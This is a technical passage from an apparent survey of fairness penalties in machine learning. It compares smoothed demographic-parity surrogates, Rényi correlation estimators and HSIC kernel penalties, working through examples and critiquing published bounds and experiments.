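For a function φ between 0 and 1 there is a simple bound. Suppose that after training everyone is within γ of the correct end, meaning that φ is at least 1 − γ for each person the classifier accepts and at most γ for each person it rejects. In the surrogate gap, each accepted person then contributes between 0 and γ to their group's average error, and each rejected person between −γ and 0, so each group's average lies between −γ and γ. The difference between the two averages is then at most 2γ in size. If the smoothed gap is at most ε,

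true gap ≤ ε + 2γ

The factor of 2 is necessary. If φ is 0.9 for everyone in one group and 0.1 for everyone in the other, then γ = 0.1, the smoothed gap is 0.8 and the true gap is 1, so the two gaps differ by 2γ.

Yao and colleagues give a smaller bound for σ(wx), ½ε + γ, but it is wrong for this function. In the running example at w = 10, ε is 0.383 and γ is 0.017, so their formula gives 0.21, about half the true gap of 0.40. The bound ε + 2γ gives 0.42. The error is in their appendix, where the proof starts with a φ that passes through the origin and relies on φ(−x) = −φ(x). It then substitutes σ(wx), which equals ½ at the origin and lacks that property. Their formula does hold for a surrogate that runs from −1 to 1, such as 2σ(wx) − 1. That surrogate has twice the ε and γ of σ(wx), so its bound is ½(2ε) + 2γ, which is again ε + 2γ.

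*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) adapts the theorem to functions between 0 and 1 and gives the formula ε + γ. This is closer but still too small, because the proof rescales φ to run from −1 to 1 without also doubling γ. For the two groups at 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.9 when the true gap is 1.

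γ depends on the trained model as well as the function, whichever constant one uses. If everyone in A has a score of −0.04, σ(10x) is 0.40, so γ is 0.40 and the bound is 0.80, which guarantees very little. Yao and colleagues relax the condition by allowing k people to violate it. Someone on the correct side of the threshold is never more than ½ from the correct end, so each exception adds at most ½ divided by the size of their group. A few exceptions therefore matter little in a large group but can matter a lot in a small one. They conclude that a moderate w is enough and that groups of similar size help. When they resampled the training data to even out the groups, the classifiers became fairer but sometimes less accurate.

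### Correcting one group's average

Yao and colleagues also propose a way to shrink the error without changing the curve. Their balancing method multiplies φ by a factor b for one of the groups, and chooses b so that the smoothed gap equals the true gap for the current model:

b = (average φ in A − true gap) / average φ in B

Here the true gap is A's acceptance rate minus B's. With the sigmoid, the running example gives b = (0.40 + 0.40) / 0.40 = 2. The smoothed gap becomes 0.40 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.40, which is correct.

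This factor is right only for the model that produced it, so the method has to iterate. It trains a classifier without a penalty and computes b, then repeatedly retrains with the corrected penalty and recomputes b, smoothing each new value slightly with the previous one, until b changes by less than 0.01. If b reaches zero or below, the method resets it to 1. With the raw score, b could easily fall that low. In the running example b would be 0.009, which nearly deletes B from the penalty, and if A's score were −0.39 instead of −0.41, b would be negative.

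The tests all used linear classifiers. The table gives each surrogate's average gap on test data, first without balancing and then with it.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.060 → 0.053 | 0.037 → 0.032 | 0.039 → 0.035 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 → 0.041 | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.039 → 0.036 |
| Hinge | 0.051 → 0.042 | 0.035 → 0.029 | 0.033 → 0.033 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 → 0.037 | 0.021 → 0.024 | 0.034 → 0.031 |
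| Sharpened sigmoid | 0.029 → 0.037 | 0.014 → 0.013 | 0.030 → 0.029 |

Bounded surrogates did better on Adult and Bank Marketing. On Adult, bounding the function reduced the gap from 0.060 to 0.033, and sharpening it reduced the gap to 0.029. Balancing helped the unbounded surrogates in every case but one, where the gap stayed the same. It made both sigmoids worse on Adult and the plain sigmoid worse on Bank Marketing. Yao and colleagues suggest that forcing the error towards zero on the training data can overfit, much as a very low training loss can. The changes from balancing could also be due to chance, since none exceeded 0.011 and all were within one standard deviation across runs.

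The Bank Marketing column is particularly suspect. Buyl and colleagues count 4,640 positive outcomes among its roughly 41,000 records, so a classifier that rejected everyone would be about 88.7% accurate and have a gap of zero. The sharpened sigmoid reached 88.9% accuracy, against 91.0% without a penalty, so it lost nearly all of the model's advantage over rejecting everyone. On Adult, where rejecting everyone is about 76% accurate, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.5%, which is still well above that baseline.

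The sharpened sigmoid also had an extra setting, w, to tune. Yao and colleagues picked it from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on a validation set with 5% of the data. In Bank Marketing, that set has about 100 people in the smaller age group, too few to measure differences of one or two percentage points reliably.

### A constraint on a smoothed step

Khatti and colleagues combine a different curve with a hard constraint. They start from a ramp, min(max(0, t + 0.5), 1), which rises in a straight line from 0 at t = −0.5 to 1 at t = 0.5, where t is the distance of the model's output from the threshold. The ramp contains two max functions, and they smooth each one with

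max(z, 0) ≈ ½(z + √(z² + μ))

where μ is a small positive number. Replacing t by αt, with α above 1, makes the curve steeper. The result, like the sharpened sigmoid, is smooth and nonconvex.

The smoothed step should be easier to train with at high steepness, although the paper does not argue this. Far from the threshold, its slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the distance, while the sigmoid's shrinks exponentially. With a steepness of 50 on the running example's scores and μ = 0.01, the slope at A is about 0.0003, which is small but about four thousand times the sigmoid's.

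The constraint applies the 80% rule to smoothed acceptance rates, with an adjustable ratio δ in place of 0.8. Like Cotter and colleagues, Khatti and colleagues prefer a constraint to a penalty because choosing a penalty's strength requires repeated training. They add that a constraint keeps the smoothed gap at or below ε, as the theorem above assumes, and that the penalties in Yao and colleagues' experiments did not guarantee this.

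They tested the idea on Adult, with a network of two hidden layers, and on Law School, a dataset of about 20,800 US law students grouped by race, with a linear model. They trained with a method that repeatedly solves a small quadratic problem with linearized constraints. Without extra steepness, the smoothed step almost achieved the requested ratios, but the sigmoid fell far short because the distance t was too small. Their networks end in a sigmoid, so with a threshold of 0.5, t runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, where σ(t) runs from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of two smoothed rates therefore can't fall below about 0.61, and any model meets a constraint of δ = 0.6. With the steepness α set to 50, the requested and achieved ratios matched closely for both curves.

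A penalty gave less predictable results than the constraint. On Law School, making the penalty stronger did not always make the model fairer, which Khatti and colleagues attribute to an objective that becomes harder to minimise. But the comparison is not exact, because their penalty was the square of the smoothed demographic parity gap, while the constraint limited a ratio. A squared penalty also has less effect as the gap closes, so some unfairness nearly always remains. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against this particular penalty than against penalties in general.

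Accuracy with δ = 0.8 shows the cost of the constraints. The second criterion in the table is one the paper calls equal impact.

| Constraint | Adult | Law School |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| Equal impact | 84.6% | 89.9% |
| Both | 75.7% | 90.1% |
| Same answer for everyone | 75.6% | 89.1% |

Khatti and colleagues present the combined result as evidence that the method can satisfy several criteria together. On Adult, it does so by rejecting almost everyone. The model classifies about 32 more of the 26,048 people correctly than rejecting everyone would, and rejecting everyone automatically satisfies the ratio constraint because both rates are zero. Law School is also a weak test, because accepting everyone is already correct 89% of the time, so the constraints could not lower accuracy much.

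Training with the tighter curve was also slower. On a laptop processor, an average training run on Adult took 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance. Khatti and colleagues argue that constraints make up for their extra computation by reducing the tuning needed, which is plausible for models of this size. Deep networks still have no standard method of constrained training, according to *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*.

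## What does Rényi correlation capture, and what does it still lose?

Rényi correlation is zero only when two variables are independent, so it can detect dependence that covariance misses. How much this helps depends on which model output it measures. In the training method of Baharlouei and colleagues, with two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the penalty reduces to a rescaled difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This is a better target than a difference in average scores, but the penalty is still zero in the running example, even though the classifier accepts 40% of B and nobody in A.

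### The definition

The ordinary correlation between two variables is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. It can be zero even when one variable fixes the other exactly. If U is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, its correlation with U² is zero, because U² falls as U rises towards zero and then climbs again. Rényi correlation allows any transformation of each variable first, and keeps the highest correlation that a pair of transformations can reach:

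ρ(U, V) = max over f and g of E[f(U) g(V)]

where f(U) and g(V) must have mean 0 and variance 1. For U and U², the best choice is to square the first and leave the second alone, which gives a correlation of 1. According to *Statistical dependence* (2018), which reviews measures of this kind, Gebelein seems to have introduced it in 1941, and its purpose was to avoid this weakness of ordinary correlation. Many papers call it the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) coefficient.

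If U and V are independent, E[f(U) g(V)] is the product of two zero means, so ρ is zero. If they are dependent, some event about U and some event about V, such as "the score is above 2" and "the person is in B", happen together more or less often than they would if U and V were independent. Let f equal 1 when the first event happens and 0 otherwise, define g the same way for the second, and standardize both. Their correlation is not zero, and ρ is at least its absolute value.

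Thresholding the score to accept or reject is one of the permitted functions f, so the Rényi correlation between score and group is at least as large as the correlation between the decision and group, whatever the threshold. *Node-private community estimation in stochastic block models* (2026) gives the general rule, a data-processing inequality, that applying a function to either variable cannot raise the Rényi correlation.

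### Computing it for discrete variables

A search over all functions sounds hopeless, but a function of a variable with c possible values is just a list of c numbers. Baharlouei and colleagues use a theorem that Witsenhausen proved in 1975 for this case. Take the matrix Q with entries

q_ij = P(U = i, V = j) / √(P(U = i) P(V = j))

Then ρ is the second largest singular value of Q. If we multiply each number in the lists for f and g by the square root of the probability of its value, the requirements of mean 0 and variance 1 make both lists vectors of length 1, and E[f(U) g(V)] becomes the first vector times Q times the second. Over all vectors of length 1, the largest value of this product is the largest singular value, which is always 1. As *Maximal correlation under cardinality constraints* (2026) notes, constant functions attain that value, but the requirement of mean 0 rules them out.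 The best remaining choice gives the second singular value.

Suppose a classifier accepts 30% of A and 10% of B, and the groups are equally large. The shares of the whole population are then 0.15 accepted in A, 0.05 accepted in B, 0.35 rejected in A and 0.45 rejected in B, and Q is

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.474 | 0.158 |
| Reject | 0.553 | 0.712 |

The product of the two singular values equals the determinant, which is 0.474 × 0.712 − 0.158 × 0.553 = 0.25. The first singular value is 1, so the second, which is the Rényi correlation, is 0.25.

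With only two groups there is a shortcut. A variable with two values has only one function with mean 0 and variance 1, apart from its sign, so there is nothing to search for on the group's side. Baharlouei and colleagues prove that

ρ = √(1 − γ / (P(S = A) P(S = B)))

where γ is the smallest mean squared error with which one can predict the group, coded 0 or 1, from the decision. The denominator is the variance of the group, which is also the error of a prediction that ignores the decision. So ρ² is the share of the variance in group membership that the decision explains. In the example, 75% of accepted people and 43.75% of rejected people are in A. Predicting those shares leaves an error of 0.234 against a variance of 0.25, and √(1 − 0.234/0.25) is again 0.25.

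### The two training algorithms

Baharlouei and colleagues add λρ² to the training loss. Their measure needs a discrete label, but the model outputs probabilities during training, so they treat the label as a random draw. If the model gives someone an acceptance probability of 0.85, the label is "accept" with probability 0.85. A group's acceptance rate is then its average predicted probability, which has a useful gradient.

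Their algorithm for any number of groups repeats three steps:

1. Average the predicted probabilities over everyone and within each group, and fill in Q.
2. Find the singular vector v of Q that belongs to the second singular value. It holds one number per group and marks the contrast between groups that the labels currently reveal most strongly.
3. Hold v fixed and take one gradient step on the model's parameters to reduce the loss plus λ vᵀQᵀQv.

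Because step 2 maximises over v and step 3 minimises over the parameters, this is a min-max problem. The algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point, where the gradient has size at most ε, in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can take sixteen times as many iterations. The gradient here is that of a smoothed version of the maximised objective, because the objective itself can have kinks.

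For two groups the maximisation has a closed-form solution. Code people in B as s = 1 and people in A as s = −1, and let F_i(x) be the predicted probability of class i. At each iteration the second algorithm

1. computes for each class i the weight w_i = Σ s F_i(x) / (2 Σ F_i(x)), with both sums over all the training data, which is half the difference between B's share and A's share of the people expected in that class;
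2. holds the weights fixed and takes a gradient step on the average over people of loss + λ Σ F_i(x) (s w_i − w_i²), where this last sum runs over the classes.

Because the weights are the exact maximisers, each iteration is an ordinary gradient step on the maximised objective, so the number of iterations grows as 1/ε². This matches the known lower bound for general non-convex problems. The proof assumes that the total probability of each class stays above some positive constant, which is reasonable with a softmax output.

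With average probabilities of 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B, the weights are −0.25 for acceptance and 0.06 for rejection. The penalty then lowers acceptance probabilities in A and raises them in B, pushing about one and a half times as hard in B. The push on the probability is the same for everyone in a group, but its effect on the score is largest near the threshold, where the sigmoid is steepest. A person with an extreme score has little influence, unlike under the covariance penalty.

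Neither theorem guarantees the best solution, since a stationary point of a non-convex objective need not be its minimum. Both also assume that every step uses the full training data. Baharlouei and colleagues trained a small neural network on Adult with batches of 128, which the theorems do not cover and which bias the estimated penalty. Training took 915 seconds with the penalty, about 25% longer than the 731 seconds without it.

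The method extends to several sensitive attributes by treating each combination of their values as one group, so two binary attributes make four groups. For equalised odds, it sums one penalty for each true label.

### Two groups and two outcomes

When the decision and the group each have two values, Rényi correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Binary Random Variables* (2019) states this formula, and *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024) derives it. *Node-private community estimation in stochastic block models* explains that every function of a two-valued variable is linear, so there are no nonlinear transformations to choose from.

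Let p be the share of people in B and q the overall acceptance rate. The covariance between decision and group is p(1 − p) times the difference in acceptance rates, by the same algebra that applied to scores. Dividing by the standard deviations √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)) gives

ρ = parity gap × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

For two groups and binary decisions, the Rényi correlation is the demographic parity gap multiplied by the standard deviation of group membership and divided by the standard deviation of the decisions. With acceptance rates of 0.3 and 0.1 in groups of equal size, that is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.25. The same gap can therefore produce quite different penalties, depending on the group sizes and the overall acceptance rate.

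| Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Share of people in B | Parity gap | Rényi correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 10% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 21% | 1% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A gap in acceptance rates raises the Rényi correlation more when acceptance is rare. This is arguably sensible, since 21% against 1% is a more drastic disparity than 60% against 40%. The same gap raises it much less when one group is small. Because training penalises ρ², the last row adds about a seventh as much to the penalty as the second, although the acceptance rates are identical. Small groups are more likely when several sensitive attributes are combined into one.

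The formula also limits how large the gap can be for a given ρ. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision is at most 0.5, so the gap cannot exceed ρ when the groups are the same size. When B contains 5% of people, the gap can be up to 2.3 times ρ.

Baharlouei and colleagues attribute their advantage over the covariance penalty to nonlinear dependence, which covariance cannot capture. In experiments with two groups and two outcomes that explanation cannot be right, because the Rényi penalty has no nonlinear transformation to find. Training replaces the acceptance rates by average predicted probabilities, so the penalty is

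λ × p(1 − p) × (average probability in B − average probability in A)² / (q(1 − q))

with q now the average probability over everyone. This is the sigmoid version of the smoothed gap, squared and normalised. It improves on covariance for two reasons. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so extreme scores cannot dominate the group averages. And the normalisation makes it harder to lower the penalty by shrinking every probability. Halving the probabilities from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.05 halves the difference but lowers ρ only from 0.25 to 0.17. It doesn't remove the incentive, because ρ still goes to zero as everyone's probability does.

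With three or more groups, transforming the group variable can reveal disparities that covariance with a numeric group code misses. Suppose three equally large age bands, coded 1, 2 and 3, have acceptance rates of 20%, 50% and 20%. The covariance between decision and code is zero, while the Rényi correlation is 0.31, because the group transformation g can assign a high value to the middle band and a low one to the others. The variant of Zafar and colleagues with one covariance per group would also detect this pattern.

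### Random decisions and thresholded decisions

In the running example, the average predicted probability is 0.40 in both groups, so both weights in the second algorithm are zero. The penalty and its gradient for every person are therefore also zero. The hard decisions, however, have a parity gap of 0.40 and an overall acceptance rate of 0.20, so their correlation with the group is 0.40 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.5. The table adds the Rényi correlation between the group and the score itself.

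| Output of the model | Rényi correlation with the group |
|---|---|
| Label drawn at random with the predicted probability | 0 |
| Hard decision | 0.5 |
| Score, taken as a number | 1 |

The last value is 1 because the score determines a person's group. Only people in A score −0.41, and only people in B score 1.73 or −2.20.

The zero in the first row is correct for a bank that lends by lottery, accepting each applicant with probability equal to the model's prediction. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which builds on a related penalty, uses an extreme case in a proof. The model's output is random and does not depend on the applicant, so the penalty is zero.

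Banks avoid lotteries because they are less accurate than thresholding and can give different answers to people with identical applications. In the example, if the predicted probabilities are accurate, thresholding is right for about 74% of people and the lottery for about 65.5%. A developer who trains with this penalty and then thresholds the output gets the accuracy of hard decisions without the fairness that the penalty measured.

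Acceptance rates can differ almost completely between groups even when the penalty is zero. If everyone in group A has a predicted probability of 0.49, while about 96% of group B have 0.51 and the rest have 0, both groups average 0.49 and the penalty is zero. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts nobody in A and about 96% of B.

Conditioning on the true label helps in the running example but leaves much of the error. Among people who would repay, the average predicted probability is 0.40 in A and 0.74 in B, which gives a Rényi correlation of 0.34. The hard decisions accept none of these people in A and 85% in B, which gives a correlation of 0.86.

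Baharlouei and colleagues allow the probabilities to come from a deterministic classifier, which assigns each person a probability of 0 or 1. The penalty would then exactly equal the squared correlation of the hard decisions. But these probabilities change in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, which is the problem the penalty was meant to solve.

An evaluation based on average probabilities, like that of Buyl and colleagues, cannot detect this error. Such evaluations are not unusual. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* that researchers only sometimes threshold the predictions in binary classification before computing the gap.

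### Measuring dependence on the score itself

The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the Rényi correlation between the group and the score. By the data-processing inequality, the hard decision cannot have a larger correlation with the group than the score does, so

parity gap ≤ ρ(score, group) × √(q(1 − q)) / √(p(1 − p))

at every threshold, where q is the acceptance rate at that threshold. Covariance on scores and Rényi correlation on random labels offer no such guarantee.

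The guarantee requires more than parity does. In the second small dataset from Zhang, Wu and Wu, half of each group is accepted, but the accepted people score 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The Rényi correlation is 0.71 because a score of 1 or 2 reveals the group. A strong penalty would therefore rule out this fair classifier, just as a strict covariance constraint does. *Maximal correlation under cardinality constraints* discusses a version that allows only two-valued transformations. This version is closer to what a decision rule can do, but it is much harder to compute for complicated variables.

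Calculating Rényi correlation directly from a sample fails when scores are continuous. If every score in the sample is different, some function maps each score to the right group, so the sample Rényi correlation is 1 for any model, including one whose scores are pure noise. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, describe this overfitting for pairs of continuous variables. Every usable estimator therefore has to restrict the transformations or smooth the data, and each restriction makes the estimate differ from the true value in a different way.

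### Estimators for continuous attributes

The same difficulty arises when the sensitive attribute is continuous, such as age or the share of white residents in a town. The problem is milder if the decision is yes or no, because only the attribute's transformation, g, is free. The best g is the acceptance rate at each age, rescaled, and ρ² is the variance of that rate across ages divided by q(1 − q), so one only needs to estimate the acceptance rate as a function of age. If the model's output is also continuous, as in insurance pricing, both transformations are free. Exact values are then rarely available, as *A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations* (2012) points out.

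**An upper bound from densities.** Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, penalise a quantity that is never smaller than ρ². The squared singular values of Q, leaving out the first, add up to the χ² divergence between the joint distribution of U and V and the distribution they would have if independent:

χ² = Σ P(U = i, V = j)² / (P(U = i) P(V = j)) − 1

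Since ρ² is the largest term in that total, ρ² ≤ χ². For continuous variables, integrals of probability densities replace the sums. Kernel density estimation estimates these densities from the data by putting a small bell curve on each data point and adding up the curves.

For discrete variables, *Maximal Correlation Secrecy* (2014) also gives an upper limit on χ². If the variable with fewer values has m of them, χ² is at most (m − 1)ρ². With two groups, χ² and ρ² are equal, so using one in place of the other loses nothing. With continuous variables there is no such limit. For two jointly normal variables with ordinary correlation r, the singular values after the first are r, r², r³ and so on, so ρ² = r² and χ² = r²/(1 − r²). At r = 0.5 these are 0.25 and 0.33, but at r = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 4.26. A penalty on χ² therefore weighs much more heavily on strong dependence than a penalty on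 ρ², though both are zero only when the variables are independent.

The χ² quantity, now called exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI), has stayed in use longer than Rényi correlation as a penalty for discrete attributes. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) proves that a small ERMI also limits the violation of demographic parity. This guarantee applies to the label used to compute ERMI, so if that label is a random draw from the predicted probabilities, the thresholded decisions can still be unfair.

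**A lower bound from neural networks.** Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, object that a Gaussian density estimate is a strong assumption, which makes the method hard to apply to all kinds of data. They use two small neural networks in place of f and g. On each batch, their method

1. runs the model's outputs through one network and the sensitive attribute through the other;
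2. subtracts each network's batch mean and divides by its batch standard deviation, so that the requirements on f and g hold;
3. averages the products of the two results, which is the estimated correlation;
4. changes both networks to raise this average, and changes the model to lower the prediction loss plus λ times the average.

For demographic parity, Grari and colleagues penalize the Rényi correlation between the prediction and the protected attribute. They can also use the prediction error in place of the prediction, which requires only that the errors be independent of the attribute. A car insurer could then charge young drivers more if they do have higher claims.

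Networks of a fixed size can only represent some functions, so the maximum correlation over those functions is at most the maximum over all functions. Grari and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound, at least on the training data. They tested it on samples of 500 artificial pairs, where V was a nonlinear function of U plus noise. Without noise, the true value was 1, and the network estimator reached it even when the function was discontinuous or very jagged, while kernel density estimation and a method based on random sine curves gave lower estimates. With noise, the networks gave the highest estimates throughout, which Grari and colleagues interpret as the most accurate.

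A neural network's estimate of Rényi correlation can exceed the true value. It is a lower bound only on the sample's maximum correlation, which can lie far above the true value. Giuliani and Lombardi found that the network estimator overestimated the correlation when U and V lay on a noisy circle. The transformations it learned also gave poor correlations on new points from the same distribution.

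**Polynomials.** Giuliani and Lombardi restrict f and g to polynomials of degrees that the user chooses. They find the coefficients that make the two polynomials most correlated by solving a least-squares problem with one constraint. Raising a degree never lowers the estimate, so the user can raise the degrees until the estimate stops changing much. On three standard datasets, this happened at around degree 3. The method is deterministic, whereas the network estimator's results varied noticeably over 30 runs on the same data.

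A faster variant fixes one polynomial at degree 1, solves an ordinary least-squares problem in each direction, and keeps the larger result. As a training penalty on the same three datasets, it added six or seven seconds to training time, compared with 33 to 42 for the full method. But it misses dependence in which neither variable is a function of the other, such as the circle. The full method, with degree-5 polynomials on both sides, also underestimated the dependence in V = sin(U²), which oscillates too quickly for them to fit.

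In the same tests, the kernel density estimator of Mary and colleagues often gave values that were too low, even though the method starts from an upper bound. Smoothing blurs the joint distribution and weakens the measured dependence, so an upper bound computed from the smoothed densities may not hold for the original data.

Giuliani and Lombardi then trained neural networks to keep the estimated correlation below a threshold, adjusting the penalty strength automatically. The sensitive attribute was income when they predicted child poverty, the share of white residents when they predicted violent crime, and age when they predicted income on the Adult dataset. The table gives the estimated correlation on training data and then on held-out data, using the same estimator as in training.

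| Data | Threshold | Polynomials | Faster variant | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census 2015 | 0.4 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.35 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.3 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.46 |
| Adult | 0.2 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.20 |

The constraint held on new data for two datasets. On Communities and Crime, all three estimators exceeded the threshold on held-out data, the network estimator by the most. The prediction model overfitted this dataset badly even without a constraint, explaining all the variance in the training data but only 52% in the held-out data, so the estimators are probably not the only cause. The columns are also not directly comparable, because the faster variant, which gave a held-out value of 0.36, can miss dependence that the full method would have found.

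### When independence is more than the goal

Estimators of Rényi correlation for continuous outputs all aim at full independence. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) argues that this is often stricter than the fairness goal. For example, the goal may be only that average salary recommendations not differ by age. Full independence also forces the spread, tails and shape of the recommendations to match at every age, which can reduce accuracy even when the averages are already equal.

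They penalise the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute, and estimate that average with a second network that predicts the model's output from the attribute. This penalty is closely related to Rényi correlation. If we transform only the attribute and not the prediction, the highest squared correlation between the two equals this variance divided by the total variance of the predictions.

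In experiments on 21 partly synthetic regression tasks and on Communities and Crime with ten sensitive attributes, the method matched or beat existing ones in the trade-off between accuracy and this variance. But the method minimises the same variance that the comparison uses. The results therefore show that one can optimise the weaker criterion directly, even with many attributes, but not whether it is the right criterion.

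Whether equal average predictions are a meaningful goal depends on how the predictions are used. They are for an insurer that charges the predicted price. But a bank that accepts everyone above a threshold uses only whether each prediction clears it, so equal averages still allow the gap in the running example.

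## How does the HSIC penalty work, and what does the kernel decide?

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up the squared covariances between many transformations of a model's output and the sensitive attribute. A function called the kernel determines which transformations are included and how much weight each one gets. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the output and attribute are independent, so it detects the disparity in the running example that doesn't show up in average predicted probabilities. With a linear or very wide kernel, HSIC compares little more than group averages and barely detects the disparity.

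### Kernels

A kernel k(u, v) takes two values and returns a number for how similar they are. The simplest is the linear kernel, k(u, v) = uv. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / (2σ²))

where σ is the bandwidth. It equals 1 for identical values and falls to 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. With σ = 0.25, predicted probabilities of 0.40 and 0.85 have a similarity of 0.20. With σ = 2.5 their similarity is 0.98.

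Every kernel also corresponds to a list of transformations. For example, the kernel uv + u²v² comes from turning u into the pair (u, u²) and v into the pair (v, v²), multiplying the pairs entry by entry, and adding the products. The linear kernel's list contains only u. The Gaussian kernel's list contains every power of u, multiplied by a common factor, and the higher powers get less weight as the bandwidth grows.

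HSIC computes the covariance of every entry in the output's list with every entry in the attribute's list, then sums the squared covariances. In the running example, the plain covariance between predicted probability and group is zero because both groups average 0.40. But the average squared probability is 0.16 in A and 0.295 in B, so adding u² to the output's list is enough to make HSIC positive. Because its lists are fixed, HSIC avoids the search for the most revealing transformation that Rényi correlation requires.

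### The sample formula

Nobody has to write out an infinite list, because the similarities contain all the necessary information. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, give the estimate for n people as

HSIC = (1/n²) Tr(K H L H)

K is the n × n table of similarities between people's outputs, L is the same table for their sensitive attributes, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The matrix H, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere, does the centring. It subtracts from each similarity the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the overall average. The formula is then the average, over all pairs of people, of the centred output similarity times the centred attribute similarity. (Some authors divide by (n − 1)² instead of n².)

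The next table does this for the running example with σ = 0.25. The attribute kernel equals 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, and centring changes these values to 0.5 and −0.5.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Similarity of outputs | Centred | Centred similarity of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 25% | 1 | 0.196 | 0.5 |
| Upper B with upper B | 4% | 1 | 0.962 | 0.5 |
| Lower B with lower B | 9% | 1 | 0.476 | 0.5 |
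| Upper B with lower B | 12% | 0.01 | −0.270 | 0.5 |
| A with upper B | 20% | 0.20 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| A with lower B | 30% | 0.49 | −0.178 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and averaging the products, weighted by the shares, gives 0.098. This is positive because people in the same group on average have more similar outputs than people in different groups.

### With two groups, HSIC is a distance between distributions

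As with the raw score, the covariance of each entry in the output's list with group membership is p(1 − p) times the difference between its group averages, where p is again the share of people in B. Summing the squares gives p²(1 − p)² times the sum of the squared differences in group averages, and that sum has a name of its own, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With the same-group kernel on the attribute, each term appears twice, once for membership of A and once for membership of B, so

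HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD²

A different kernel on the attribute only changes the 2 to another constant. The MMD itself needs just three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

In the example this is 1 + 0.525 − 2 × 0.371 = 0.78. Multiplying by 1/8, the factor for equal groups, gives 0.098 again. Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced both measures in 2005 and 2006, according to *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021).

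The factor p²(1 − p)² makes the penalty weak when one group is small. In Bank Marketing, the same difference between the groups' outputs produces an HSIC about 30 times smaller than it would with equal groups, while the covariance is only 5.5 times smaller.

### What the bandwidth decides

The following table shows the MMD for the running example at different bandwidths, with the same predictions in every row. The last column shows how fast the squared MMD changes as everyone's probability in A changes.

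| Bandwidth σ | Similarity of 0.40 and 0.85 | MMD² | Slope at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | practically 0 | 1.52 | 0.000002 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

At σ = 2.5 the penalty has almost vanished, although the classifier still accepts 40% of B and nobody in A. When the bandwidth is much larger than the spread of the outputs, the squared MMD is approximately

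(difference in means)² / σ²

plus terms that shrink with σ⁴. The group means are equal here, so only the smaller terms remain, and the largest of them is ¾ × (difference in variances)² / σ⁴, or 0.00035. A wide Gaussian kernel therefore behaves almost like a linear one. Predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes any bandwidth of 1 or more wide. A larger λ can offset the shrinkage, but it amplifies a difference in means just as much, so whatever the groups' averages differ by will dominate the penalty.

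A very narrow kernel fails in the opposite way. At σ = 0.05 the measured distance is large, but the kernel similarity between anyone in A and anyone in B is near zero. Small changes to the outputs keep it there, so the penalty has no useful gradient, as with an over-sharpened sigmoid. At σ = 0.25, gradient descent raises the lower part of B and lowers the upper part. Neither the plain covariance of the probabilities nor the Rényi penalty would change anyone's output in this example.

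Even with a well-chosen bandwidth, a small HSIC doesn't guarantee a small demographic parity gap. Suppose training moves all the probabilities ten times closer to 0.5, so that A is at 0.49 and the two parts of B are at 0.535 and 0.46. The decisions don't change, so the demographic parity gap stays at 0.40. But all distances have shrunk tenfold, which has the same effect as making the kernel ten times wider, and the squared MMD at σ = 0.25 falls from 0.78 to 0.0003. As with the sharpened sigmoid, only the prediction loss discourages this. With a Gaussian kernel, an HSIC of exactly zero guarantees parity at every threshold, but a value close to zero guarantees much less.

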